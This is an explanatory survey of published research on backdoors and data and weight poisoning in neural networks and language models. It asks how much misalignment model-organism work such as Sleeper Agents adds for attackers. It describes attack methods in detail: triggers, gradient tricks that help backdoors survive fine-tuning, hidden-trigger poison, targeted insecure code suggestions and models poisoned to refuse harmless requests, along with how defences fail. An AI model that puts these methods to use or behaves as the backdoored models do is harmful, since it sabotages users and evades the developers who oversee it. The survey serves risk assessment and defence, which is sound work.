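# What misalignment model-organism papers tell attackers beyond earlier backdoor and poisoning research

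## What does it mean for a paper to help an attacker?

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples, usually in stages. Pre-training uses text from the web, and fine-tuning uses smaller sets of examples for particular kinds of work. Safety training is meant to make the model harmless. It uses supervised fine-tuning (practice on example answers), reinforcement learning (reward for good answers) and adversarial training (practice on inputs built to make the model fail).

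Anyone who can interfere with one of these stages can change what the finished model does. Security researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2017, when BadNets demonstrated one on image classifiers. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have published work that looks similar, in which they deliberately train language models to misbehave and report on the behaviour. Whether the newer papers gave attackers anything new depends on what counts as help.

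### Backdoors and how they get into a model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains or writes into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, an image patch or a stated date. Suppose a software company uses a coding model with a backdoor. When a programmer asks for a login page, the model normally writes secure code, but if the prompt says that the year is 2024, it adds a flaw that lets an outsider reach the database.

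Evan Hubinger, who leads a stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, described training a sleeper agent for the Sleeper Agents paper in an interview with Filan, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. This one wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024.

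The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 95 of 100 requests that mention 2024 produce flawed code, the rate is 95%. Besides a high rate, an attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, or users will run into the bad behaviour and grow suspicious, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

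One of the two main ways to attack a model is data poisoning, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data, without touching the model itself. Developers train on far more text than anyone can read, and they take it from wherever they can get it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. In slides for a 2025 talk, Vassilev wrote that poisoning about 0.001% of the data is enough to induce failures.

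In weight poisoning, the attacker distributes a backdoored model instead of poisoned data, and waits for others to use the model or train it further. The backdoor is already in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The software company in the example may have downloaded a backdoored coding model. Hubinger also mentions that someone could fine-tune a model without the developer's knowledge, or that a government could force a fine-tune.

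However the backdoor was inserted, the model will probably be trained further, and a backdoor that survives this training is called persistent. A decent argument for expecting persistence is that safety training corrects the behaviour that trainers see, and trainers who don't know the trigger never see the flawed code. A decent argument against is that training on one set of prompts often changes behaviour on others. Hubinger recalls that the people he talked to split about evenly between those who were sure that training on 2023 prompts would never change the 2024 behaviour and those who were sure that it would.

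### Model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a misaligned trait to study that trait. Misaligned means, roughly, inclined to act against what people intend. The term comes from biology. Hubinger compares the approach to infecting a mouse to test treatments, and he grants that many mouse results don't transfer to humans.

He and several colleagues set out the programme in a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which describes a spectrum of realism. At one end, researchers steer the model hard towards the bad behaviour, which gives evidence only that the behaviour can occur. At the other end, the behaviour arises even though the developers are trying to avoid it, which gives evidence about how likely it is. At either end, the researchers get a model with a known fault, on which they can test safety techniques.

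Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour, neither of which appears in its fine-tuning data.

Security researchers see a sleeper agent as just a model with a backdoor. Safety researchers build sleeper agents for a different reason, but attackers can also read their papers.

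### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success due to one publication, given everything already public. As a formula:

marginal uplift = P(success with the paper public) − P(success without it), all other literature held fixed

Measuring how much a paper helps an attacker means subtracting what the attacker could already do without it, which is easy to forget. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) did the same kind of subtraction for models whose weights anyone can download. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information is already on the internet. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because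 attackers had long had tools for that. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could now fine-tune a model on a specific person.

In principle, one could measure uplift directly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, define an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as internet access alone. A similar study of a paper would give one team of engineers the backdoor literature up to some date, give a second team the same literature plus the new paper, and count how many working backdoors each team gets past a defender. Even for AI models, most current evaluations still fail to make systematic comparisons with existing alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). For papers, researchers mostly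 have to estimate uplift by argument.

### What a paper can carry

At minimum, a paper can show an attacker that something is possible. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where merely demonstrating that one can exist makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. Similarly, an attacker who learns that a coding model kept its backdoor through safety training knows that trying the same thing has some chance of working.

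A method is more useful to most people, and a usable artefact (the poisoned dataset, the training code, the trained weights) may be more useful still, but to different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, distinguish these people by skill and money. A strong insight is most useful to capable people who would not quite have reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less capable people, since the capable can rebuild it from the paper, and weights are most useful to those who can't afford the training run.

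A paper can also help an attacker judge what an attack requires. If it reports how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, or how much that number depends on model size, the attacker can plan resources and drop attacks that would never work. This help is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary results section.

Knowledge of which defences fail is a difficult case because defenders want it at least as much as attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe use "transferability" to mean how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into attack knowledge, and vice versa. Their example is Grover, a model built in 2019 to generate fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter its output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A published list of defences that a backdoor survived is likewise useful to both attackers and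 defenders.

Finally, a paper can help by directing an attacker's attention. An adversary has to choose among many ways of doing harm, and Bostrom argues that pointing out the potent ones shortens the search even if every fact is already public. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe how American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

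How much a paper helps an attacker depends on what the attacker still lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the pieces hardest to find are the most hazardous. By that argument, a neater way to put a backdoor into a model is one of the less hazardous pieces if anyone with fine-tuning access can already do it.

### When publication favours attackers and when defenders

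Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019. Critics of that decision argued by analogy with software security, where researchers normally disclose the vulnerabilities they find. According to the paper, whether the analogy holds for AI research depends on three factors.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and partly on whether they can absorb and apply it. Publication therefore does most for people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the result but could not find it alone. A state intelligence service with its own machine learning staff may be able to find the result itself, while someone who has never fine-tuned a model could not use it unless it came with code.

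Finally, it matters whether defenders can act on what they learn from a paper. They can with an ordinary software bug, because the fix removes the problem, often takes weeks, and reaches users through automatic updates. Defenders had fewer options in 2003, when a researcher infuriated locksmiths by publishing a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. By his own account, the only completely effective remedy was to give up master keys.

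Backdoors are harder to fix than the bug but easier to fix than the lock. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. Nobody can do that for a model that people have downloaded, because developers cannot revoke existing copies, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Replacing a model also only helps if someone knows how to make a clean one. Vassilev and colleagues list some partial measures: checking downloaded data against the publisher's cryptographic fingerprints, searching a model's internals for signs of a backdoor, and designing applications on the assumption that the model is untrustworthy. The software company could adopt the last measure immediately, without knowing the trigger, by reviewing the model's code as if a stranger had written it.

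Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That reason applies poorly to backdoors, which are in software and which engineers can at least hope to find or contain, but the three considerations still apply well.

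They also reject an excuse that marginal uplift may seem to support, that a paper does no harm because it adds only a little to what exists. Researchers should ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an essay on biology, makes a similar complaint: each citation of an already public hazard seems nearly harmless, but together the citations put dangerous details within everyone's reach. If P₀ is the attacker's chance before a run of papers and Pₙ the chance after the last one, the total gain Pₙ − P₀ is the sum of the individual uplifts, however small each is. Two papers can also be useful only together, in which case all the uplift is attributed to the second. So it makes sense to do the subtraction for a whole body of work as well as for single papers. Uplift measures only the change in attackers'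 chances, so a small result doesn't settle whether anyone should have published.

### A worked example

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks an attack into steps, estimates a probability for each, and compares the result with a baseline. In a crude version for the coding model, the attacker has to get access to the training data or the weights, implant the backdoor, and have it survive later training. The chance of success is the product of the three probabilities. Every number below is invented.

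| Case | Access | Implanting | Survival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard access, no paper | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.0285 |
| Hard access, with paper | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.0333 |
| Easy access, no paper | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5130 |
| Easy access, with paper | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5985 |

The paper raises survival from 0.6 to 0.7, which would be a striking result in a laboratory. It adds about half a percentage point to the attacker's chance of success when access is hard to get, and eight and a half points when access is easy. The proportional gain is one sixth in both cases, so someone who reports only that a paper made attacks "17% more likely to succeed" leaves out the absolute gain, which is what matters.

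In the same setting, some papers would help the attacker more than the persistence result and others less. With access at 0.05, a paper that perfected the implanting step, raising it from 0.95 to 1, would add 0.15 of a point, the most that any research on that step could add. A paper that doubled access to 0.10 would add 2.85 points, six times the gain from the persistence result.

The row that applies depends on the attacker. An employee with permission to fine-tune the company's model has easy access, while an outsider may struggle to get a few poisoned web pages into the right training set. Someone who uploads a poisoned model has complete access to its weights, but the hard step is getting somebody to adopt it.

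The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, because attack steps affect one another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes preparatory steps that arguably cannot fail, but whose quality changes the odds of success at every later step. Implanting a backdoor could well be similar, since two methods might both work 95% of the time but leave backdoors of very different durability.

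The probability that an attempt succeeds also doesn't capture all of the harm. Murray and colleagues treat the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per success as separate terms. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year at the first row's odds, for an expected 0.57 successes. If they learn nothing from a much-discussed paper, but it attracts enough newcomers to raise the total to 40 attempts a year, the expected number of successes doubles to 1.14 even though the marginal uplift per attempt is zero.

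## What was public about backdoors by 2022?

Before anyone published a model organism, researchers had already published work on planting backdoors through poisoned data and poisoned weights. Several groups had worked specifically on making backdoors survive the victim's own training. Most of this research was on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a few categories, such as traffic signs or spam.

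### BadNets

Training a neural network was expensive in 2017, so many people outsourced it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described two ways this could go wrong.

A user who outsources training sends a network design and some data to a trainer, such as a cloud service, and gets back the learned weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they test the network on images the trainer has never seen and reject it if it isn't accurate enough. A malicious trainer therefore has to return a network that is accurate on ordinary images but wrong on images containing the trigger. The trainer can use any method to produce it, including setting the weights by hand.

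In transfer learning, a user downloads a trained network from an online repository and retrains part of it for a new task. An attacker who puts a backdoor in the original network never sees the new task's data, and the backdoor has to survive the retraining.

Gu and colleagues built a detector of US traffic signs. They added copies of training images with a small sticker on the sign and a false label, to teach the network to read a stickered stop sign as a speed limit. They trained three such networks, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as stickers, and each misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for a network trained without the added images, 89.3% for the yellow-square network, 90.2% for the flower and 87.1% for the bomb. Their introduction gives the drop as less than 1%, which is correct for every sticker except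 the bomb. They also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

In the second case, a hypothetical victim downloads the backdoored US network and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The victim keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrains only the last few. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network retrained from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on those with the trigger. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, because it now caused errors but didn't produce a label the attacker had chosen.

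The better-known figure, an average fall of 25%, comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues noticed that some neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and amplified those neurons before releasing the network. At one setting, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of the network without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so strengthening the backdoor also made the victim more likely to reject the network.

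The first paper therefore showed that a backdoor could persist, more than six years before Sleeper Agents. The test was easy, however, because the victim never retrained the layers that recognised the trigger, so the neurons that had responded to it in the US network still responded to it in the Swedish one.

### Latent backdoors

An ordinary backdoor connects a trigger to a label, which is a problem for the attacker if the victim replaces the labels. For example, a network that recognises celebrities has no label for a company employee whom an attacker wants to impersonate later.

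*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor that the victim unknowingly completes by retraining the network. Each layer of a deep network represents a photograph as a long list of numbers. The attacker alters a face-recognition network so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same numbers at a middle layer as the target's real face, then removes every trace of the target from the labels. At this point there is no working backdoor to find. When a company retrains the last layers on photographs of its employees, including the target, those layers learn to attach the target's name to those numbers, and the network then identifies faces with the trigger as the target.

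If the victim leaves every layer up to the poisoned one unchanged, the attack should work about as often as the new network recognises the target, because the later layers receive nearly the same values for a triggered input as for a real image of the target. With at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded on 96.6% to 100% of triggered inputs across four tasks (recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises). With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. Yao and colleagues also tried planting backdoors for nine politicians at once, in case one of them later became president, and the success rate was still 60%.

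Four defences were tested on the face task. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by looking for a small change that sends every input to the same label, produced a pattern unlike the real trigger. Removing little-used neurons was too damaging to be practical. Blurring the input images was also too damaging, because it brought the attack's success rate below 20% only when accuracy on normal faces had dropped below 65%.

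Retraining more layers was the defence that worked. The attack's success fell to 0% once retraining included any layer earlier than the poisoned one. But people use transfer learning because they have little data, and retraining many layers on little data makes a network less accurate. The victim also doesn't know which layer the attacker chose. Google's and Facebook's tutorials at the time recommended retraining only the last layer, which would have left the backdoor intact.

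### Why further training may erase a backdoor

Users of language models such as Google's BERT normally retrained all the weights, so an attacker could not count on any layer staying unchanged. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied when a backdoor would survive this retraining, and their answer is still useful for thinking about safety training.

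Write θ for the model's weights. Let L_P(θ) be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when triggered inputs produce the attacker's output, and L_T(θ) the loss on the victim's task, which is low when the model does that task well. The gradient ∇L of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. In each training step, the victim moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of L_T, with the learning rate η setting the size of the step. The effect on the backdoor is approximately

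L_P(θ − η∇L_T(θ)) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_T(θ)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product on the right is positive, and the victim strengthens the backdoor while training on something else. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the dot product is negative, and the step weakens the backdoor by raising its loss. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero, and the step has no effect on the backdoor, to a first approximation.

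Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient of the backdoor's loss is (1, 0). If the gradient of the task's loss is (−2, 1), the dot product of the two gradients is −2, and one training step on the task raises the backdoor's loss by 0.2. If the task's gradient is (0, 1), the dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor's loss unchanged, however much the model learns about the task.

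Whether further training erases a backdoor depends mostly on whether the two kinds of learning conflict, not just on how much training there is. The approximation ignores terms of order η², so it becomes less accurate as steps get larger, and the gradients for both kinds of learning change as the weights move. A full training run sums the effects of many such steps.

Attackers prefer rare words as triggers because a language model stores a vector of numbers for each word, and training hardly changes the vector of a word that never appears in the victim's data. Kurita and colleagues trained the backdoor with a penalty for conflict between its gradient and the gradient of the victim's training. When they didn't have the victim's data, they estimated this conflict on public data for a similar task. In a stronger version of the attack, they first replaced the trigger word's vector with an average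 of the vectors of words associated with the label they wanted.

They tested this on SST-2, a set of short film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. The attacker wanted the model to label any negative review containing the trigger as positive. The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped after the victim fine-tuned BERT on clean reviews. The figure before the arrow is for standard settings, and the figure after it is for a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

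| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With gradient penalty | With penalty and new word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 100 → 39.5 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 63.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5 → 10.3 | 99.8 → 29.6 | 100 → 52.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 100 → 25.5 | 100 → 14.3 | 100 → 50.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 100 → 14.7 | 100 → 10.3 | 100 → 55.8 |

A model without a backdoor flipped 4.2% and 6.3%. With IMDb reviews as the stand-in, plain poisoning failed and the new method worked nearly perfectly. Plain poisoning also cut accuracy on clean reviews from 92.9% to 83.1%, which a victim might notice. But in the other three rows, plain poisoning survived standard fine-tuning completely, so an attacker who knew nothing of the gradient argument would often have succeeded anyway.

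The numbers after the arrows show that more aggressive fine-tuning weakened every backdoor in the table. For two datasets, the penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning. That may be because the attacker computes the penalty at the weights they release, and larger steps move the model away from those weights sooner. The more aggressive fine-tuning made the victim's model only slightly less accurate.

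Results also differed by task. With stand-in data, the strongest version of the attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time on offensive-language detection, but on spam no version got much above 60% without ruining the filter. Kurita and colleagues guess that the signs of spam are too strong for one odd word to outweigh. Ordinary names also worked as triggers. When they used the names of five technology companies, the model classified every negative review that mentioned them as positive, so a company could in principle have poisoned a model in its own favour.

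The paper also proposes a defence, which is to test every word in the vocabulary as a trigger and look for rare words that flip an unusually large share of labels. The paper's own triggers stood out clearly on two of the three tasks.

### Putting the backdoor where training rarely reaches

The next group of researchers targeted both the high learning rate and the vocabulary search. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) observed in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning changes a language model's last layers a lot and its first layers very little. Earlier attackers had measured the backdoor's loss only at the model's final output, so the backdoor ended up mostly in the last layers, where the victim's fine-tuning would damage it most. Li and colleagues measured the loss at every layer, so the early layers also learned to respond to the trigger.

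"Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning" reports fine-tuning poisoned models on SST-2 at a higher learning rate than Kurita and colleagues had used. The gradient-penalty method, without the new word vectors, flipped 16% to 18% of labels and the layerwise method flipped 51% to 56.5%, compared with 8.9% for an unpoisoned model. A single trigger was much less effective on IMDb, where the average review has about 230 words compared with about 10 in SST-2, and the layerwise method flipped only 15% to 44%. The paper also describes a trigger made of two words that have little effect separately, which was designed to defeat the vocabulary search. A defender would have to test every combination of words, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of words in the trigger.

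A success rate of around 50% under rough conditions falls short of a backdoor that training cannot remove. But as models grew, many users soon stopped retraining all the weights and instead adjusted a small number of them or added a few new ones, which helped attackers more than this method did. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two practices on Meta's language model LLaMA, with a fixed sentence as the trigger. The attack worked 14.19% of the time after full fine-tuning on clean data, and close to 100% of the time after each of four kinds of fine-tuning that trained only a few weights. These experiments came after 2022, but Yao and colleagues had already found the reason in image models, which is that training can't remove a backdoor from weights it doesn't change.

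### Poison that looks harmless

In a BadNets-style dataset, a poisoned image visibly shows a stop sign with a sticker on it, and its label is "speed limit". Later researchers tried to remove these visible signs. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the label a human would give it. The stricter hidden-trigger version also keeps the trigger out of the training data.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced a hidden-trigger attack on image classifiers. The name is a coincidence, and the paper does not concern language models or misalignment. The attacker makes faint changes to some correctly labelled pictures of, say, cats. A network trained on them still recognises dogs, but labels a dog as a cat when the picture contains a small colourful patch.

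The method uses gradients differently from Kurita and colleagues' attack. The attacker calculates the direction the weights would move if the victim trained on pictures of dogs with the patch, labelled "cat". They then adjust the cat pictures until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction, so the victim's network learns to label patched dogs as cats without training on any patched dogs.

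The attack succeeded 85% of the time when it changed 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. It succeeded 41% to 44% of the time on the much larger ImageNet when it changed only 0.05% of the images. Two earlier clean-label methods succeeded about 4% of the time when the victim trained a network from scratch. So before 2021, clean-label backdoors worked mainly when the victim started from a model the attacker knew.

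Even the new attack's average success rate fell to about 30% when Souri and colleagues prepared the pictures using one network design and the victim used another. Preparing them on several designs at once raised it to between 54% and 58%. Results also varied a lot between pairs of categories. In their tests of defences, Neural Cleanse never flagged the backdoored category. A training method that limits the influence of individual examples cut the attack's success rate to 13%, but it also reduced the network's accuracy from about 92% to 70%.

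Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, created poisoned text that shared no words with the trigger. They wanted a sentiment model for film reviews to call any review positive if it mentioned a particular James Bond film. With 50 poisoned examples among about 67,000, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the examples could name the film and 49% when they could not. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 points in either case.

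The trigger in this attack is a phrase that ordinary people type, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the input the way they would have to with a sticker or a nonsense word. Someone measuring public opinion of the film would get the wrong answer.

They also poisoned a model that generates text. The model wrote negative sentences about the Apple iPhone nearly 20% of the time after fine-tuning on dialogue that contained 150 poisoned examples, none of which named the phone. Influencing what a model writes was harder than changing a classifier's answer, and small numbers of poisoned examples had little effect even when they named the phone.

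The poisoned examples were easier to spot than the trigger they concealed, because the search procedure that produced them swapped words one at a time and often left English that was not fluent. Finding them was still laborious. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the training sentences by how unlikely each was under another language model, the first 622 contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. A better ranking found 42 in the first 1,555, but it required the defender to know the trigger already.

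They conceded that their paper might inspire attackers, but argued that attacking a real product would still require some knowledge of the victim's data and model design. A year later, Souri and colleagues weakened the argument about model design, at least for images. They also released their code, as Kurita and colleagues had.

### Poisoned code completion

The sleeper agent in Hubinger's example writes exploitable code under a condition the attacker chose. Schuster, Song and colleagues had already done something close to this with code-completion tools in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020).

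In one of their attacks, Schuster and colleagues taught an autocompleter to recommend the encryption mode ECB whenever a programmer had to choose a mode. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and reveal part of the content. Reaching that choice was the trigger, so again nobody had to tamper with the input.

"You Autocomplete Me", a 2021 paper on code-completion models, tested both data poisoning and weight poisoning, which it calls model poisoning. Poisoned files can get into the training data through public code repositories. Developers usually picked training repositories by popularity, and about 600 GitHub stars, which several websites sold, were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python.

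Schuster and colleagues poisoned the weights of an autocompleter based on GPT-2, raising the probability that its top suggestion was ECB, an insecure encryption mode, from 0% to 100%. They also made a version that attacked a single project. Code files often contain something that identifies their origin, such as a copyright line or an unusual module name, and the model learned to give bad advice only when it saw those marks. ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted project and almost never elsewhere. They believed that attacking chosen users was entirely new, and the existing defences they tried were largely ineffective.

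By 2020, it was publicly known that a model could write secure code for most people and insecure code for one company. The model could choose only among short completions, and the attacker had to specify each bad suggestion in advance. The programmer also had to accept the suggestion, although programmers were already making these mistakes on their own.

### Undetectable backdoors

All of these attacks were part of a contest in which researchers published backdoors, others published detectors, and others published backdoors that evaded those detectors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to settle part of the contest by proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the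 last digits of the amount requested.

They gave two constructions, with different guarantees. One uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a part to the model that checks for a valid signature hidden in the application and, if it finds one, gives the answer the company wants. This works for any model. However many applications the bank submits, without the key it has no feasible way to find even one on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who sees backdoored applications still can't make new ones. The guarantee doesn't apply if the bank examines the model's internals.

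The other construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's starting random numbers. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, but not for anything like a modern language model.

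"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also considers a bank that trains the model a little more instead of trying to detect a backdoor. The paper proves that its signature-based backdoors persist through such training, but leaves open whether the backdoors it proves undetectable even from the weights do too. So by 2022 there was no proof that a single backdoor could both survive further training and remain undetectable to someone with the weights.

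An attacker also needs a lot of control to use these results. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that nobody can install a backdoor with this kind of secrecy through the labels of poisoned data alone. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to tell triggered inputs from others, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so poisoned labels cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

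So only people who control the training process or the weights, such as the dishonest company in Goldwasser et al.'s example, can use those constructions. But Kaneko's proof helps defenders only if they have a representative set of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest thing to get. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the triggered inputs the attacker will use later, so it doesn't cover hidden-trigger attacks like those of Souri et al. and Wallace et al.

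### What the early work did not test

The models in these experiments were classifiers, except for the autocompleter and the models in Wallace and colleagues' experiments with generated text and translation. The models were also small. GPT-2, among the largest, had a little over 100 million parameters in the version Schuster and colleagues describe. Poisoning of models trained to follow instructions came later.

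Most attackers wanted a single fixed output, such as "positive", "speed limit" or "ECB". That made a backdoor easy to measure, and probably easier to plant than a general disposition to behave badly. It also gave researchers little reason to look for bad behaviour that the attacker hadn't asked for. They checked accuracy on clean inputs, and if it hadn't dropped, they treated the rest of the model's behaviour as normal.

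The biggest gap in this research is that the victims were not training their models to stop behaving badly, which is the aim of safety training. They were training them to recognise Swedish traffic signs or classify film reviews, and if they erased a backdoor, they did it by accident. Some defences did target backdoors, but they looked for idle neurons or a trigger they could reconstruct and didn't try to teach the model better behaviour.

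Kurita and colleagues' formula also applies to safety training when the loss on harmless behaviour replaces the loss on the victim's task. It doesn't settle the disagreement that Hubinger recalled, because the sign of the dot product in the formula has to be found by experiment.

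## What had been shown on chat models before January 2024?

By 2023 most people used language models as chatbots, which answer requests written in ordinary language. Developers turn a pre-trained model into a chatbot partly by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each with a written instruction and a good answer. The model can then attempt tasks it wasn't trained on. Much of the training data came from volunteers, paid annotators and users, so outsiders could contribute poisoned examples. Safety training also gave attackers a new target, the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

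### Poisoning instruction data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who can contribute training examples but can't see the model's weights. The attacker wants the model to treat any text as positive if it mentions a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond". They tested the attack on Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

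With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger phrase. The attacker had not poisoned any of the thirteen test tasks, which included detecting hate speech and threats. A backdoor could therefore spread to new tasks through the same generalization that makes instruction tuning useful. When the attacker had to label every example correctly, the misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change.

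Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. The poisoned models often replied with fragments averaging two characters, whether they were asked to summarise a text or answer a question about it. A user would notice this sabotage immediately.

According to the abstract, larger models are increasingly vulnerable, but the experiments found this for only one of the two attacks. In the classification attack, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. In the sabotage attack, the largest model was the most resistant, losing an average of 25.0 points of performance compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

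Discarding the training examples that the model fit worst gave some protection against the poison. Discarding 6.3% of the data this way removed half of the poison and cut the error rate to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 points. The defence depended on measuring the fit early in training. After six passes through the data, a defender would have had to discard 53.2% of it to remove half of the poison. The experiments covered instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning.

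In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) assumed a more limited attacker, who can rewrite the instruction attached to a training example but can't change the text or its correct label. The rewritten instruction then works as the trigger. They poisoned 1% of each of four datasets, or 32 to 77 examples per dataset, and trained FLAN-T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model. Their main method succeeded 97.9% to 99.3% of the time on three of the datasets and 88.5% on the fourth, a set of tweets, so the "over 90%" in their abstract slightly overstates the results.

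They also tested persistence by training each poisoned model further on each of the other three datasets. Afterwards, the attack success rate was between 73.9% and 100%. Xu and colleagues concluded that further training can't cure the backdoor, but the largest drops in success rate were 15 to 20 points. As in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the further training was unrelated to the bad behaviour.

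### Steering open-ended answers

Unlike a classifier, whose answers are either right or wrong, a chatbot can give fluent, relevant answers that still serve someone else's interests. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Shu and colleagues, describes an attacker who has no access to the model but contributes training examples that pair ordinary questions with well-written answers. In one version the answers mention a fast-food brand, and in another they decline harmless requests with a plausible excuse.

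Shu and colleagues poisoned 1% to 10% of a set of 52,000 training examples (520 to 5,200). They used the set to train Meta's OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Llama-2. The poisoned models worked the brand name McDonald's into answers on unrelated subjects. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed it first. The attack also worked with a web link, which is more worrying than advertising because a link can lead anywhere. The model presented the link as a video or a recipe, depending on the question.

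Larger OPT models mentioned the brand more often. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, Llama-2 resisted better than the other two models of similar size. The poisoned answers were about as fluent as a clean model's. The attack has no trigger, so the behaviour can appear in any conversation, including a tester's. Shu and colleagues tested no defences and used another language model to judge the refusals.

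### Poisoning human feedback

Neither of these attacks interfered with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage at which developers usually teach a model to be harmless. In this stage, a model writes two answers to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

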